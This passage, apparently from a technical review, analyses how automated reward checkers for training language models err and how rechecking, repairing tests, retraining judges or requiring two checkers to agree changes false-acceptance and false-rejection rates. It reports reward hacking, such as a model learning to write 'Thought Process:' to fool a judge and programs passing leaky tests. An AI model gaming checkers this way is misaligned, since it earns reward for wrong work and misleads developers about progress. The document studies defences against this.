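TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one seven-billion-parameter model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The models were trained on questions for which the rule-based checker had rejected right answers, so the gain from an ordinary training set would probably be smaller.

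Rechecking rejections can't remove wrong acceptances, and it may add some. Suppose the first checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. A second model then rechecks the rejections, accepting 93% of the right answers among them and 3% of the wrong ones. This lowers the false rejection rate to 1.4% but raises the false acceptance rate to about 4%. J improves from 0.79 to 0.95, but a model in training can now earn rewards for about four times as many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report the false acceptance rate for TinyV. Language models used as judges can also be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs because the judge accepted it.

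If a developer knows where a checker fails, repairing it there may take little work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested 16 programs per task from the untrained model to find tasks whose tests accepted programs that failed the extra tests. On the tasks the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. By calculation, repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the rewards for programs that fail the extra tests, though some of the 18 rank among the worst because the extra tests are themselves wrong. Training with the extra tests on every task hardly improved accuracy on new tasks, so repair in that case mainly made the reward a more accurate measure of progress.

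Repair mattered more when a model could learn one trick for every task. The stricter logic checker that Helff and colleagues tested closed the loophole completely. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained a language-model judge on the short texts that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search found texts that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A repair covers only the errors that someone has found, and it changes the error rates, so the developer has to audit the checker again.

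### Requiring two checkers to agree

For a checker of research, false flags are often the errors to remove, so the second checker should examine the flags. An item then counts as flagged only if both checkers flag it. If their errors are independent given the truth, the false-positive rates multiply:

α = α₁α₂.

The cost is more missed flaws, because either checker can now miss one:

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂).

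With two checkers like the one in the running example, α falls from 0.30 to 0.09, β rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and J rises from 0.60 to 0.72.

If the false flags have a correlation c, the combined rate is

α = α₁α₂ + c√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂)),

which is 0.09 + 0.21c here. The table assumes that the two checkers still miss flaws independently.

| Correlation of false flags | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
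| 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 0.19 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

When the correlation is above about 0.57, the pair is worse than either checker alone. For one-tailed results, two programs that both assume two-tailed tests are close to the last row, where the second program's only effect is to add the flaws it misses.

A second checker with different weaknesses is much more useful. Suppose the first checker flags all sound one-tailed results but no other sound results, while the second flags a random 30% of all sound results. Each misses a random 10% of flaws. If a result is flagged only when both checkers flag it, α(x) for one-tailed results falls from 1 to 0.30 and J(x) rises from −0.10 to 0.51. The verdicts on these results become informative again, and the developer can correct the remaining errors with a separate matrix for each kind of result.

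Adding more language models may not provide this independence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another study found larger benefits from modeling the judges' shared biases, but neither study tested its method in reinforcement learning.

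The table matches each kind of error to the remedies that suit it.

| Error | Remedy | What it needs | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with the same rates for all items | Forward or backward correction | Average error rates | Yes, with artificial and natural errors |
| Random within recognisable kinds, J(x) well above 0 | A separate matrix for each kind | An audit of each kind | Only for classifying images and texts, by Xia and colleagues |
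| Blind spot, J(x) near or below 0 | Repair the rule | Knowledge of the blind spot | Yes, by Helff and colleagues on logic tasks |
| Blind spot that the developer can't repair | Drop the verdicts or replace them | The same knowledge, and other labels if replacing | No direct comparison |
| Right answers rejected for their form | Recheck rejections | A small second model | Yes, by Xu and colleagues on mathematics |
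| Wrong programs accepted by weak tests | Repair the worst tests | Sample programs and better tests | Only replacing all the tests, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* |
| False flags that two checkers don't share | Require agreement | A checker with different blind spots | No |
| Unknown or changing pattern | Audited rewards | Random, accurate audits throughout training | No; Wang and colleagues tested a related method |
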